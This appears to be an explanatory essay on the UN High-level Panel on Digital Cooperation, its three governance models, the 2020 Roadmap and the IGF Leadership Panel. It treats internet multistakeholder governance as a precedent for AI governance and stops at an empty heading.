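# The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, the Roadmap and the Global Digital Compact: internet governance as a model for governing AI

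## How the internet is governed, and why the UN convened a panel in 2018

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation was a group of 20 people who worked out, between 2018 and 2019, how governments, companies and others might cooperate better on digital technology. Secretary-General António Guterres set out a plan for carrying out their recommendations in the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among states on digital policy that led to the UN's scientific panel on AI and yearly dialogue on AI governance.

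The panel, the Roadmap and the Compact all draw on the example of the internet, which no treaty organisation runs. Engineers write its technical standards in one body, a non-profit corporation coordinates its names and addresses, and a yearly UN meeting discusses policy. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and academics take part in each of these alongside governments, an arrangement called multistakeholder governance. The alternative is multilateral governance, in which states negotiate and decide, and others at most advise or observe.

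### The IETF and ICANN

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the shared rules computers use to exchange data. Anyone may take part. A standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that any individual can post. According to the IETF's slides for newcomers, the chairs of a working group then ask whether the group wants to adopt the draft. If it does, the group revises the text until the chairs judge it ready and pass it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the committee that controls the process. A committee member reviews the draft and can send it back. The draft then goes to the whole community for a "last call", in which "anyone can comment" for two weeks, according to an IETF slide from 2005. The committee's members then vote, and a single blocking objection holds up the draft until its authors have dealt with it. An approved draft becomes an RFC,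 a numbered document in the series that contains the internet's standards.

Working groups do not vote. The chairs look for "rough consensus", which exists once the group has addressed every objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. The technical argument matters more than the number of people on each side. In the slides' example, a group might lack rough consensus with a hundred people in favour and five against, and might have it with five in favour and a hundred against.

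The IETF revises its own rules through the same process. The engineers Rich Salz and Scott Bradner posted a revision, *The Internet Standards Process* (2025), as individuals. A working group adopted the text and replaced it with its own version, which was still a draft in June 2026. In that version, Salz and Bradner (2026) write that the internet works through "voluntary adherence to open protocols and procedures". They describe two grades of standard. A Proposed Standard is stable and widely reviewed, but usually doesn't need to have been implemented. An Internet Standard needs significant implementation and successful use in practice, and many specifications never reach that grade.

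The IETF has no inspectors and no penalties. Manufacturers follow its standards because otherwise their equipment could not exchange data with everyone else's. AI safety standards lack this incentive, because a model runs just as well if its developer ignores all the standards that other developers follow.

The second body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), is a non-profit corporation in California. The lawyer Andrew Updegrove, in *WSIS, ICANN and the Future of the Internet* (2005), summed up its job as supervising two databases. The smaller is the root zone file, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. The larger holds the numerical addresses of individual computers, which five regional registries pass on in batches to internet providers. Adding a top-level domain is technically trivial, Updegrove noted, since the name only has to be unique, but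 deciding who may have one is hard.

"Anyone can attend an ICANN meeting," its head, Paul Twomey, said in Information Today in 2005. Groups of domain-name companies, other businesses and internet users draft policies, a board decides on them, and governments advise through their own committee. These policies carry more force than an IETF standard because the domain name system has only one root. A company that wants to run a domain like .com therefore needs a contract with ICANN that obliges it to follow the policies.

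Open participation did not give everyone equal influence. Updegrove quotes an analysis from the Georgia Institute of Technology's internet policy project, which found that interest groups had captured ICANN several times, mostly to the benefit of American companies. In 2002 industry representatives removed the users' seats from the board, which an expert on democratic process from the Carter Center called a "coup".

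### The dispute at WSIS and the making of the IGF

Most governments objected instead to one state holding so much power over something that all the others had come to depend on. The ITU's *Internet Governance* page recorded that the US Department of Commerce had final authority over the root zone file in 2005. The department could overrule ICANN and, in theory, could have removed a country's domain from the file and cut that country off. By Updegrove's account, American officials had interfered little and everyone agreed that the technical work was good. There was also older resentment over the allocation of addresses. In the internet's early days, IBM received 33 million and Stanford University 17 million, against 9 million for the whole of China. The resentment persisted in 2005, even though the imbalance was gone.

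These complaints came together at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The summit was meant to bring the benefits of the internet to poorer countries, but arguments over who should control the internet soon displaced that goal. The Register (2003) described a clear split between the United States, Europe and Australia, which backed ICANN, and China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which backed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency organising the summit. IPS, a news agency, counted Saudi Arabia among the ITU's supporters too.

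The governments in Geneva could not agree on how the internet should be governed. They called for it to be run in a "multilateral, transparent and democratic" way, with the full involvement of companies and civil society, so each side could cite wording that supported its position. They reserved policy authority to states as a "sovereign right", and asked the Secretary-General to set up a working group to define internet governance and propose what to do about it.

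The 40 members of the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) came from governments, companies and civil society and took part as equals. They agreed that internet governance covers the shared principles, rules and procedures that all three groups develop "in their respective roles", a broad definition, and that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in it. They could not agree on what should replace the American role, and they offered four models. In one, a Global Internet Council under the UN would take over the Commerce Department's functions, with ICANN accountable to it and with companies and civil society as advisers. Another would create no new oversight body, though it might strengthen the governmental committee inside ICANN. A third would create an International Internet Council, also led by governments, mainly for matters within ICANN's remit. The last would split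 the work between a governmental policy council, a reformed ICANN supervised by that council, and a discussion forum open to all on equal terms.

The working group agreed that a forum should exist, whichever model was chosen. No global body brought everyone together to discuss internet policy. Developing countries felt this lack most because not all of them belonged to the organisations that did discuss it, such as the OECD.

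Positions hardened before the Tunis summit. Down To Earth's *Net WSIS outcome* reported that China, Cuba, Iran, India and Brazil campaigned for an international body to manage the root servers. In October 2005 the European Union also proposed putting governments in overall charge, but the American delegate refused. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tech summit ends with Internet control in question*, negotiators who were running out of time settled on the one proposal nobody opposed, a forum that could not make binding decisions.

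The summit's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) set out the bargain. Governments recognised that the existing arrangements, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, had "worked effectively", and they left ICANN in place. They asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), specifying that it would be non-binding, have no oversight function, replace no existing institution and stay out of technical operations. For the states that had wanted more, they promised a separate process of "enhanced cooperation", in which governments would handle international policy on an equal footing.

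Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance then at Syracuse University, told the Lawrence Journal-World that the United States had won a short-term victory and faced "a long-term war of attrition". He was right about the direction, since the United States gave up its authority over the root zone in October 2016. But it handed the role to ICANN's multistakeholder community rather than to the kind of UN body that some governments had asked for in 2005.

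The IGF has met every year since 2006. It has no members, and anyone can attend. The Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) from governments, business, civil society and the technical community to prepare the programme. The Tunis mandate allows the forum to make recommendations "where appropriate", but nobody has to act on them, and in practice a meeting produces discussion and a published record.

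Participants in the IGF can raise an issue without worrying that a decision will go against them, according to the compilation *IGF Delegation Readings* (2021), so governments and companies that would never accept a vote still attend. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former member of ICANN's board, described the drawback in CircleID's *The UN Panel on Digital Cooperation* in June 2019. He wrote that the IGF had collected a great deal of wisdom but had "remained a paper tiger" because no procedure carried its ideas into negotiations between governments. Those negotiations had multiplied since 2005, when the ITU was almost the only intergovernmental body with a special interest in the internet. By 2019 the World Trade Organization was discussing digital trade, the Human Rights Council was discussing privacy and free expression, and the G7 and G20 were discussing rules for AI. Each had its own officials,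 who seldom dealt with those of the other bodies.

### The High-level Panel, 2018 to 2019

Guterres announced the High-level Panel in July 2018, arguing that "current means and levels of international cooperation are unequal to the challenge", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018). The panel had nine months to identify gaps in policy, research and information and to propose ways to strengthen cooperation. Its terms of reference, reproduced in the Internet Governance Forum's *Annexes* (2019), also required it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the "prerogatives" of states, industry and the technical community. These limits left the panel little room to reopen the old dispute over ICANN.

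The co-chairs were Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba. The other 18 members, who all took part in a personal capacity, included serving ministers from Norway, Botswana, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the economist Jean Tirole, and technology executives and campaigners. Two had spent much of their careers in internet governance. Vinton Cerf, by then at Google, was one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols and had chaired ICANN's board. Fadi Chehadé had been ICANN's chief executive. The IGF also contributed through its secretariat, which is listed among the donors with the governments of China, Norway, Qatar and others, and which lent the High-level Panel a senior adviser for the first months.

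Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* records that the members met in person in New York, Geneva and Helsinki. An open call that closed in January 2019 drew 167 written submissions. According to the annexes, the members and their staff consulted over 4,000 people from 104 states, including representatives of 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations, but only 33 technical organisations. They collected concerns in the autumn of 2018 and tested draft recommendations with the same groups in the spring of 2019.

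They also published a breakdown of who had taken part. Of roughly 1,200 core participants, 40% were women and 3% were under 30. North America supplied 20% and Europe 19%, while South, Central, East and Southeast Asia together supplied 14%. About a fifth of the participants had a global remit and were not assigned to a region, so North Americans and Europeans made up about half of the rest. The High-level Panel conceded that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices", but added that the figures compared well with similar exercises in the technology sector. That may be true, but it does not address the developing countries' complaint at WSIS that others spoke for them.

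The report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), appeared in June 2019. Its authors thought that technical coordination of the sort the IETF and ICANN do worked fairly well. Social and economic questions, such as what digital technology does to human rights, jobs or trust, had no good home. They found six gaps in the existing arrangements:

- Digital issues ranked too low on national and international political agendas.
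- Technical and standard-setting bodies included too few people from small and developing countries and from groups such as women, the young and people with disabilities, and those who did get a seat often lacked the means to use it.
- So many bodies dealt with digital policy that their work overlapped, and a newcomer with a small budget had no obvious place to start.
- The issues cut across institutions. One body might treat data as a matter of technical standards, another as trade and another as human rights, with little contact between them.
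- Policymakers lacked reliable data and evidence.
- Governments, companies and civil society did not trust one another enough to work together.

Guterres was harsher at the launch, where he told the General Assembly that the systems for governing digital technology were "old, fragmented and reactive", according to UN News' *UN makes 'declaration of digital interdependence', with release of tech report*.

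The Working Group on Internet Governance had raised much of this in 2005, when it wrote that fragmented institutions made it hard for developing countries to be heard. It recommended a forum partly for that reason. The same complaint remained in 2019, even though the forum, the IGF, now existed. The High-level Panel nevertheless made a stronger IGF one of the three models it put forward for discussion.

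## The 2019 report's three models and what they meant for AI

The High-level Panel did not agree on one way to organise digital cooperation, so it sketched three models and left the choice to a later consultation. The Internet Governance Forum (2019) reproduced the Panel's proposals when it asked its participants for comments. In Recommendation 5A, the Panel asked the Secretary-General to run an "agile and open consultation process" with the three models as its starting point. It hoped for a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" by the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, and suggested he might appoint a Technology Envoy. In Recommendation 5B, it supported a "systems" approach to regulation, in which competition and consumer authorities would work with companies and the public, and test new rules in pilot zones before applying them widely.

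All three models rely on voluntary norms. The panel's members argued that principles, standards and certification schemes "should not wait for agreement on binding solutions", because the technology was changing so fast.

### IGF Plus

IGF Plus would have kept the existing forum, along with its network of 114 national, regional and youth forums. The High-level Panel wanted to fix two weaknesses. The IGF produced few results that anyone could act on, and too few officials and businesspeople took part, especially from small and developing countries. Governments, companies and civil society would therefore each get sessions on their own concerns, and four units would work around the yearly meeting:

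- An Advisory Group would replace the MAG. It would prepare the meeting and choose a few policy issues to concentrate on each year. The Secretary-General would appoint its members for three years, on the advice of states and the other groups.
- A Cooperation Accelerator would look for points on which existing IGF coalitions agreed, set up new coalitions, and connect debates at the UN with those at industry events such as the Web Summit.
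- A Policy Incubator would take requests to look at a possible gap in regulation. If existing rules could not fill the gap, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal for governments or other bodies with the power to decide. It would then collect feedback from those that adopted the proposal.
- An Observatory and Help Desk would pass on requests for help, for instance with drafting a law, to organisations that could answer them. It would also monitor trends and collect good practice.

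The Policy Incubator was the boldest addition because it would have given the IGF a regular procedure for drafting recommendations and passing them to those who could use them. Governments would still have been free to ignore the recommendations.

Voluntary contributions to a trust fund would pay for all this, and the secretariat would be linked to the Secretary-General's office. This funding looked doubtful because the existing trust fund of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) had historically failed to cover even a basic budget, as the Forum told its participants. In its *ICC BASIS response to the report*, the International Chamber of Commerce supported IGF Plus but pointed out that tight budgets were already holding back plans for a usable online archive, and asked how the Accelerator and the Incubator would find staff.

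The Chamber also liked the IGF because companies could talk there without "extensive negotiation of specific textual outcomes". It hoped the new units would keep that informality. That would have been difficult in a unit that drafts policy, because people argue over wording once they expect a government to adopt it.

### Distributed co-governance

Distributed co-governance (COGOV) borrows most directly from the internet's technical bodies. The High-level Panel's description, reproduced in EuroDIG's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*, names as precedents the "self-forming" networks of the IETF, ICANN, the regional address registries, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, which writes web standards), and the IEEE (an engineers' association that sets technical standards).

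The design closely follows a paper that Fadi Chehadé, the former head of ICANN, published while he was a member of the High-level Panel. Chehadé and Abusitta (2019), in *Digital Norms*, proposed the same three parts and described them in more detail:

- Networks would write the norms. Anyone concerned with an issue could start one. A core of about a dozen experts would draft the text, usually in less than a year, while a wider community followed the work and commented at set times.
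- Platforms would host the networks, find experts and promote the finished norms. Foundations, think tanks and universities could do this. The World Economic Forum had been the first to try, in late 2017.
- A single "network of networks" would keep a map of all the norms, find independent funders and connect researchers. To stop it from becoming a central authority, the platforms could take turns running it, a year at a time.

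The networks would have no power to enforce their norms. They would publish each norm as a voluntary solution, with instructions for carrying it out, a way to check that users had done so and a procedure for disputes. A government or regulator could then turn the norm into law and enforce it through its own institutions. Chehadé and Abusitta separated writing norms from enforcing them so that the experts could work at "Internet-speed" without waiting for legislators.

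Chehadé and Abusitta justified borrowing from internet governance by dividing the digital world into three layers. The bottom layer consists of more than 70,000 networks, the middle layer of the names and addresses that let devices find each other, and the top layer of everything people do with the other two, including commerce and politics. They argued that engineers and companies had governed the lower layers well, so the same "proven network approach" should be extended to the top. They acknowledged that the existing bodies' mandates stopped at the technical layers, so the approach had little record at the top layer.

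Slaughter and Chehadé (2019) argue that because the internet is a network of networks, "its governing structures should be, too". This does not follow even for the internet, since governments regulate many networks centrally, such as railways and banks. The argument suits AI even less. Tens of thousands of separate operators run the internet and none can command the rest, whereas the companies that build the most advanced AI models are few enough for a regulator to contact each one directly.

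The High-level Panel listed similar principles for any system of digital cooperation in Annex VI of its report. The Internet Governance Forum's *Principles and Functions of Digital Cooperation* reproduces the list. Decision-making should be "polycentric", meaning many specialised centres share it with only loose coordination. Under "subsidiarity", people should take decisions as locally as possible. Decisions should also seek consensus among the public, private and civic sectors. Chehadé and Abusitta had listed the first two principles in almost the same words, describing them as having worked for decades in the technical layers.

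The consensus principle came from the IETF, where chairs weigh the arguments of individuals and can override a large majority. The annex applies it to sectors instead, which lets each one hold out for its interests. Another principle in the annex lets communities implement norms in their own way. Internet protocols have no equivalent, because they work only if everyone implements them compatibly. For AI, local variation makes sense when a system affects one country's schools or courts. It is riskier for a model sold worldwide, because the developer can choose to be audited wherever the rules are weakest.

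### The digital commons architecture

The digital commons architecture would give each issue its own track, run by a lead organisation such as a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum. The tracks would try to make digital technology serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (its 2030 targets on poverty, health and other matters) and to reduce social harm. The lead organisations would report each year to a common meeting, where participants would review the reports, with comments but no penalties, and develop shared guidance from what the tracks had learned.

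The High-level Panel looked beyond the internet for precedents. Under the law of the sea, the deep seabed is a common heritage that no state may claim. The International Competition Network brings together national competition authorities to agree on non-binding recommended practices. The digital commons architecture is much closer to the competition network, because the law of the sea has a treaty, an authority that licenses mining and a tribunal that settles disputes. The High-level Panel proposed none of these. Most AI systems are also not a commons, since their developers own them and decide who may use them.

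One influential supporter of the model was Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that had just adopted its own AI principles. In an essay in *Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation* (Kleinwächter, Kettemann et al., 2019), he called it the most practical of the three, though he expected difficulty organising everyone into work streams. The OECD would have been an obvious choice to lead a track on AI.

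Amandeep Gill, who had helped run the High-level Panel's secretariat, argued more broadly in the same collection for learning governance through practice. He warned against "regulating for abstraction", and thought that countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya would reject global rules that covered the misuse of technology at length but not the harm from failing to use it. Tracks built around working projects in health or finance would address that concern better than a drafting committee in New York or Geneva.

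| | IGF Plus | COGOV | Digital commons architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Everyone at the IGF, plus members of the new units | Self-formed networks of experts, with wider communities commenting | Lead organisations and the participants in their tracks |
| Output | Policy proposals and advice | Detailed norms, with methods for checking compliance | Reports and shared guidance |
| Force | None, unless a government or other body adopts a proposal | Voluntary, unless an authority makes a norm into law | None; participants comment on reports |
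| UN's role | Convenes the forum and appoints the Advisory Group | Small; the networks form outside it | UN agencies may lead tracks |
| Main precedents | The IGF | The IETF, ICANN, W3C and address registries | The law of the sea and the International Competition Network |

### Recommendation 3C and an audit standard

The High-level Panel dealt with AI most directly in Recommendation 3C. It wanted developers to design autonomous systems so that their decisions could be explained and humans would be accountable for their use. "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines," the Panel wrote. It also called for audits and certification schemes to monitor AI systems' compliance with engineering and ethical standards, and said that both multistakeholder and multilateral processes should develop those standards. It did not say who would conduct the audits or propose a consequence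 for failing one.

Business responded cautiously to Recommendation 3C. In its reply, the International Chamber of Commerce welcomed dialogue about AI and asked for "flexible, globally-consistent, and market-driven policies", but it offered no support for audits or certification.

A hypothetical case shows how each model would have handled such a standard. Suppose banks in several countries use an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and a finance ministry wants independent auditors to check it. The auditors would test whether each bank can explain every refusal and whether a named person is responsible for it.

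Under IGF Plus, the ministry takes its request to the Policy Incubator, which first decides whether existing norms cover the matter. A company could argue that they do, since the OECD's principles call for transparency and accountability. If the Incubator disagrees, it forms a group of banks, developers, regulators and consumer organisations to write the standard, while the Help Desk directs other interested ministries to experts. The proposal then goes to governments, and the process stops until one of them chooses to legislate.

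Under COGOV, auditors and consumer groups can start without a request from the ministry. They form a network, find a foundation to host it, and within a year publish a standard with test procedures and a way to settle disputes. Banks and developers are free to adopt or ignore it. If a banking regulator makes the standard a condition of using AI in lending, it becomes enforceable, but only in that regulator's country. Of the three models, COGOV comes closest to enforcement because its designers planned for this step and its norms include the tests a regulator would need.

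Under the digital commons architecture, the OECD or the IEEE might lead the track on AI. Several banks might volunteer for trial audits, and the lead organisation would report the results to the yearly meeting. If other participants pointed out that the auditors never saw the training data, the meeting could issue guidance that auditors should see it. A developer that refused to hand over the data would face no penalty, but the guidance would be based on experience of real audits, which the other two models do not require.

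### Drake's objections and the replies

William Drake, an internet governance scholar at Columbia Business School, examined IGF Plus in *Considerations on the High-Level Panel’s “Internet Governance Forum Plus” Model* (CircleID, 2019). He complained that the High-level Panel's report gave only three of its 47 pages to the models, the panel's main product. People had asked probing questions about the models at meetings during the panel's work, but the final version added little to the first sketches.

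Drake conceded that the IGF also began as an outline, in the 2005 report of the Working Group on Internet Governance. It is reasonable to sketch a proposal and let others fill it in, as Recommendation 5A intended. But Drake's complaint holds, because a system meant to produce policies needs more design than a forum for discussion. In the loan example, the result would depend heavily on who sat in the policy group and how it settled disagreements, and the High-level Panel specified neither.

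He also worried about how the Cooperation Accelerator's members would be chosen. They would need to know many fields, build coalitions across continents and have enough standing to influence governments, but nobody had explained who would select them. Appointments to the MAG had already caused arguments, even though the MAG mostly plans a conference. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubted that the Accelerator was needed, because the IGF's volunteer "dynamic coalitions" were supposed to do the same work. It wanted to know why the IGF was falling short before anyone added more groups to it.

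Drake also expected the Policy Incubator to get stuck on its first task, identifying gaps in policy. A UN working group on "enhanced cooperation", the separate process promised to governments in Tunis, had spent years debating whether internet policy had any gaps and had closed without agreement. Regulators might also not welcome outsiders telling them about a gap. The Incubator would have had the advantage of examining particular requests. People who cannot agree on whether global policy has gaps may still agree that no rule covers a certain kind of loan. But a company that does not want a new rule would have reason to dispute even that.

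Drake's last objection concerned AI. Digital cooperation is a much broader subject than internet governance, and he thought that AI, robotics and blockchain each needed separate study before anyone chose an institution. In his view, the IGF should take up only the parts of a problem that clearly involved the internet. If AI needed a new body, governments should create one, and perhaps COGOV or the digital commons architecture could help shape it.

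Richard Samans of the World Economic Forum also thought that AI lay outside the IGF's remit, but drew the opposite conclusion in the collection edited by Kleinwächter and colleagues. He favoured COGOV, and listed AI initiatives that already resembled it, at the OECD, the IEEE, the World Economic Forum and the industry-backed Partnership on AI. He wrote that the IGF was "an obvious candidate" to connect the norms these groups were writing, provided its official scope grew to include digital governance in general. Wolfgang Kleinwächter had made a similar argument in CircleID that June, suggesting that IGF Plus could send liaisons to the separate intergovernmental negotiations and open them to companies and civil society.

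The replies show that AI policy needed a meeting place, but not that it should have been the IGF. The forum had experience in convening people, a skill that applies to any subject, but much of its expertise was in domain names, IP addresses and internet access, which would be of little use to the auditors in the loan example. The OECD's principles also suggest that an existing organisation could do the Incubator's job. More than 50 experts from government, business, labour, civil society and the technical community produced a draft in 2018 and 2019. The OECD's governments adopted principles based on it in May 2019, and the G20 drew on them a month later. The process was quick partly because it involved a fairly small group of similar countries, but it left most UN members out of the drafting.

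### Why anyone would follow a voluntary norm

The Internet Governance Project found COGOV interesting but asked what incentive anyone would have to carry out its norms. Chehadé and Abusitta had answered that "influence, moral, or economic incentives" might be enough, and that authorities could step in where they weren't enough. Their main example was a safety standard for industrial devices connected to the internet, which a network at the World Economic Forum published in April 2018. Samans reported in late 2019 that industries were still piloting it. The experts had written the norm quickly, as promised, but their speed is little evidence of whether companies would adopt it widely.

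Internet standards have a built-in incentive to comply. For example, networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and an operator that refused to use it would soon stop receiving traffic from other networks. The operator benefits from complying whatever its views on cooperation, and it can see immediately if it has failed to do so.

Even on the internet, this incentive is weaker than it looks, because it applies to little beyond connection. BGP does not check whether a network's announcements are true, so a mistaken or malicious operator can divert other people's traffic. Engineers have written additional standards for checking announcements, but these have spread more slowly than BGP did because a network that skips the checks stays connected and others bear part of the resulting risk. Governments have begun to take an interest. The Internet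 Governance Project's keynote speech *The power to govern ourselves* (2024) complained that the US Federal Communications Commission was asserting authority over BGP routing and that the European Commission was increasingly interested in regulating domain names.

AI standards divide in the same way. Developers readily adopt standards that connect their products to other people's. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which links AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about half a year. An audit standard is more like the security checks on BGP. The developer of the loan system would pay for the audit and might have to redesign the product afterwards, while a competitor could save money by skipping the audit. Most of the benefit would go to loan applicants.

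Buyers could provide the missing incentive. Samans pointed out that government purchasing rules can shape a young market, and the World Economic Forum was drafting guidance for governments that buy AI. If banks and ministries refused to buy unaudited systems, a developer without a certificate would lose customers, much as a network without BGP loses traffic. But the network loses traffic automatically, while buyers would have to keep refusing unaudited systems even when those were cheaper or better. Their refusal also wouldn't affect a company that builds a system for its own use.

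Vinton Cerf, a member of the High-level Panel, did not expect voluntary norms to be enough. In his preface to the collection edited by Kleinwächter and colleagues, he wrote that norms for online behaviour might become the basis for treaties, and that principles now needed "implementable norms and ultimately enforceable international treaties". He doubted that the IGF was the right place to solve such problems, though he thought its secretariat could monitor progress on them. None of the three models included a procedure for negotiating a treaty.

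## The 2020 Roadmap and what became of IGF Plus

### The consultation on the three models

Germany and the United Arab Emirates ran the consultation that the High-level Panel had called for in Recommendation 5A, with help from the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to the Secretary-General. The consultation started at the IGF's 2019 meeting in Berlin and moved online when the pandemic stopped travel. The two governments set out the results in *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), which they drafted in July and presented to the Secretary-General on 3 September.

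The discussions reached over 100 countries. About 30 "key constituents" with expertise in internet governance, including governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and technologists, supported the process and met in three virtual roundtables. Regional bodies in Africa, Latin America and the Arab world held their own sessions, and the process received more than 30 written contributions.

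IGF Plus had by far the most support. People wanted to build on what existed, avoid duplication and keep the structure simple, though many also liked COGOV's focused expert networks and hoped to add something similar to the IGF. In a survey by 14 national and regional forums, reported in the NRIs Task Force's *Consultations run across the National, Regional, Sub-Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives* (2020), 85% of 111 respondents chose IGF Plus. But the task force had aimed the survey at people with long experience of such forums, who were already likely to favour the IGF. So, to a lesser degree, were the key constituents. Neither exercise shows what AI developers or the officials who regulate them would have chosen.

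Nobody wanted the IGF to negotiate treaties, but there was less agreement on what it should produce instead. Some participants wanted it to remain a place for discussion, without pressure to agree on a text. Others wanted recommendations, to give governments and companies more reason to attend. The July draft suggested "soft law or norm-building instruments". By September this had become "non-binding policy recommendations". A working group of the IGF Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) quoted the new wording in the MAG's *Response to the paper on "Options for the Future of Digital Cooperation"* (2020). The working group endorsed these recommendations and also asked to "keep the status quo".

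The July draft also proposed a procedure like the IETF's "Request for Comments", in which the whole community could comment on a new idea. That would have copied only part of the IETF's method, because the draft gave nobody the job of judging rough consensus.

Many participants saw no need for a Policy Incubator. They preferred to give clear mandates, working procedures and more staff support to the dynamic coalitions and best practice forums, which already worked on particular topics between the yearly meetings. The Cooperation Accelerator had more support, and the two governments recommended a dedicated structure for it. The MAG's working group disagreed and preferred to spread the Accelerator's tasks among existing groups, starting with one or two small projects.

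Nearly all of this depended on money. The two governments wrote, "Without adequate and reliable financial resources there will be no IGF+." Their draft listed more UN funding as one possibility. In *EuroDIG update on Recommendation 5A/B* (2020), a summary of the final version for the European regional forum, Mark Carvell reported that the governments had since ruled out direct UN funding because stakeholders did not support it. The IGF would keep its trust fund and hire professional fundraisers.

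### The Roadmap's plans for the IGF

Guterres did not wait for the final options paper. He had already signalled his preference in the Roadmap, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), which is dated 29 May and which he launched on 11 June. In it he noted "momentum" behind IGF Plus and listed seven ideas that had emerged from the discussions:

- A high-level multistakeholder body, building on the experience of the MAG, would address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to the IGF's discussions and pass its recommendations to organisations that could act on them.
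- The IGF would concentrate on a limited number of strategic policy issues.
- A high-level segment, with tracks for ministers or members of parliament, would lead to more practical results.
- The global forum would have stronger links with the regional, national and youth forums.
- The yearly programme and the policy work between meetings would fit together better and support the Roadmap's other priorities.
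- A new fundraising strategy would secure the IGF's future and pay for wider participation.
- A stronger corporate identity and better reporting to other UN bodies would make the IGF more visible.

Guterres wrote that he supported these measures and would implement them "as appropriate". They would improve the IGF's leadership, agenda and publicity, but none would create a Policy Incubator, a Cooperation Accelerator or an Observatory. He gave the Help Desk's main task to the ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which would set up a joint facility for digital training, with a clearing house to direct requests for support to organisations that could help.

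The other two models received little attention. Guterres wrote that some participants wanted to keep examining them and that member states were considering a pilot of COGOV at national or regional level. The United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), a progress report from the following April, describes the work on the IGF in some detail but lists no such pilot. It does use COGOV's phrase "network of networks" to describe a planned network for groups working on digital inclusion.

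### The Roadmap's plans for AI

Guterres identified three problems with the AI initiatives of 2020. Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums, although they stood to gain much from the technology. The initiatives also lacked coordination. Governments, companies and other organisations had published over 160 sets of AI principles, with no common platform to bring them together. Finally, public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the use of AI and to benefit from it.

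These are close to the complaints that led to the IGF in 2005, and his remedy was similar. He promised a multistakeholder advisory body on AI, made up of member states, UN agencies, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. It would advise him and the international community on AI that was "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable". It could also share good practice, publicise the work of UN agencies, and exchange views on standards and efforts to make developers comply with them.

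An advisory body like this could bring developing countries into the discussion, but it would have trouble reducing the number of AI principles, of which there are already 160 sets. Unlike incompatible internet protocols, rival sets of principles don't cut anyone off, and a developer can cite whichever set suits it best. The body could point out where the sets overlap, but whoever wrote them would have little reason to withdraw them.

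None of the three problems concerned whether developers followed the principles they had accepted. The High-level Panel had called for audits and certification in Recommendation 3C, but the Roadmap's plans for AI included neither. Guterres was firmer about weapons, and linked the Panel's statement that machines should not make life-and-death decisions to his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. States were already discussing these weapons under an existing arms treaty.

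The UN was still consulting on the advisory body in April 2021, and Guterres did not convene it until 2023.

### The Technology Envoy and the Leadership Panel

The Roadmap also promised an Envoy on Technology, who would advise the UN's leaders and be the first point of contact for governments, companies and civil society. The Envoy's office opened in early 2021. In June 2022 Guterres gave the post to Amandeep Gill, who had worked in the High-level Panel's secretariat. Access Partnership's *UN Appoints Envoy on Technology* noted that European candidates had been expected to get the job.

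The high-level body for the IGF was harder to design. In September 2020 the MAG's working group put forward three versions but could not agree on one: a separate body alongside the MAG, an executive committee inside it, or a single leadership group with two tiers. Some members thought well-known figures could speak directly to their peers in governments and companies. Others feared such people would overshadow the IGF and compete with the MAG. The MAG had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the worry about competition was reasonable, since the Roadmap did not explain how the two bodies would divide the work.

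Guterres chose a separate body and set up the IGF Leadership Panel in 2022. The panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) reproduces its terms of reference, which provide for ten members: two each from governments, business, civil society and the technical community, and two prominent people from outside these groups. The Secretary-General appoints them for two years. The Envoy, the chair of the MAG and representatives of three host countries also sit on the panel. Vinton Cerf became chair, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa became vice-chair.

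The Leadership Panel's role is weaker than the Roadmap proposed. Guterres wanted a body to "coordinate follow-up action" on the IGF's discussions and relay its recommendations to decision-makers. Under the terms of reference, the members "highlight" possible follow-up actions and exchange the IGF's outputs with other organisations. The MAG still runs the yearly programme. The Leadership Panel also works less openly than the IGF. It usually meets under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, and publishes a summary afterwards.

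In the 2025 report, the members claimed success in giving the IGF strategic direction and raising its profile. Their evidence was mostly papers, meetings and speeches, and they gave no example of a government changing a policy as a result. They claimed less success in fundraising, which brought in just over $500,000 from private sources in 2025, compared with the $3 million a year they thought the secretariat needed. Attendance by officials, which IGF Plus was meant to increase, seems to have improved. Sixteen ministers from developing countries took part in the IGF's meeting in Norway that June, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event* (2025).

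### The dispute over a Digital Cooperation Forum

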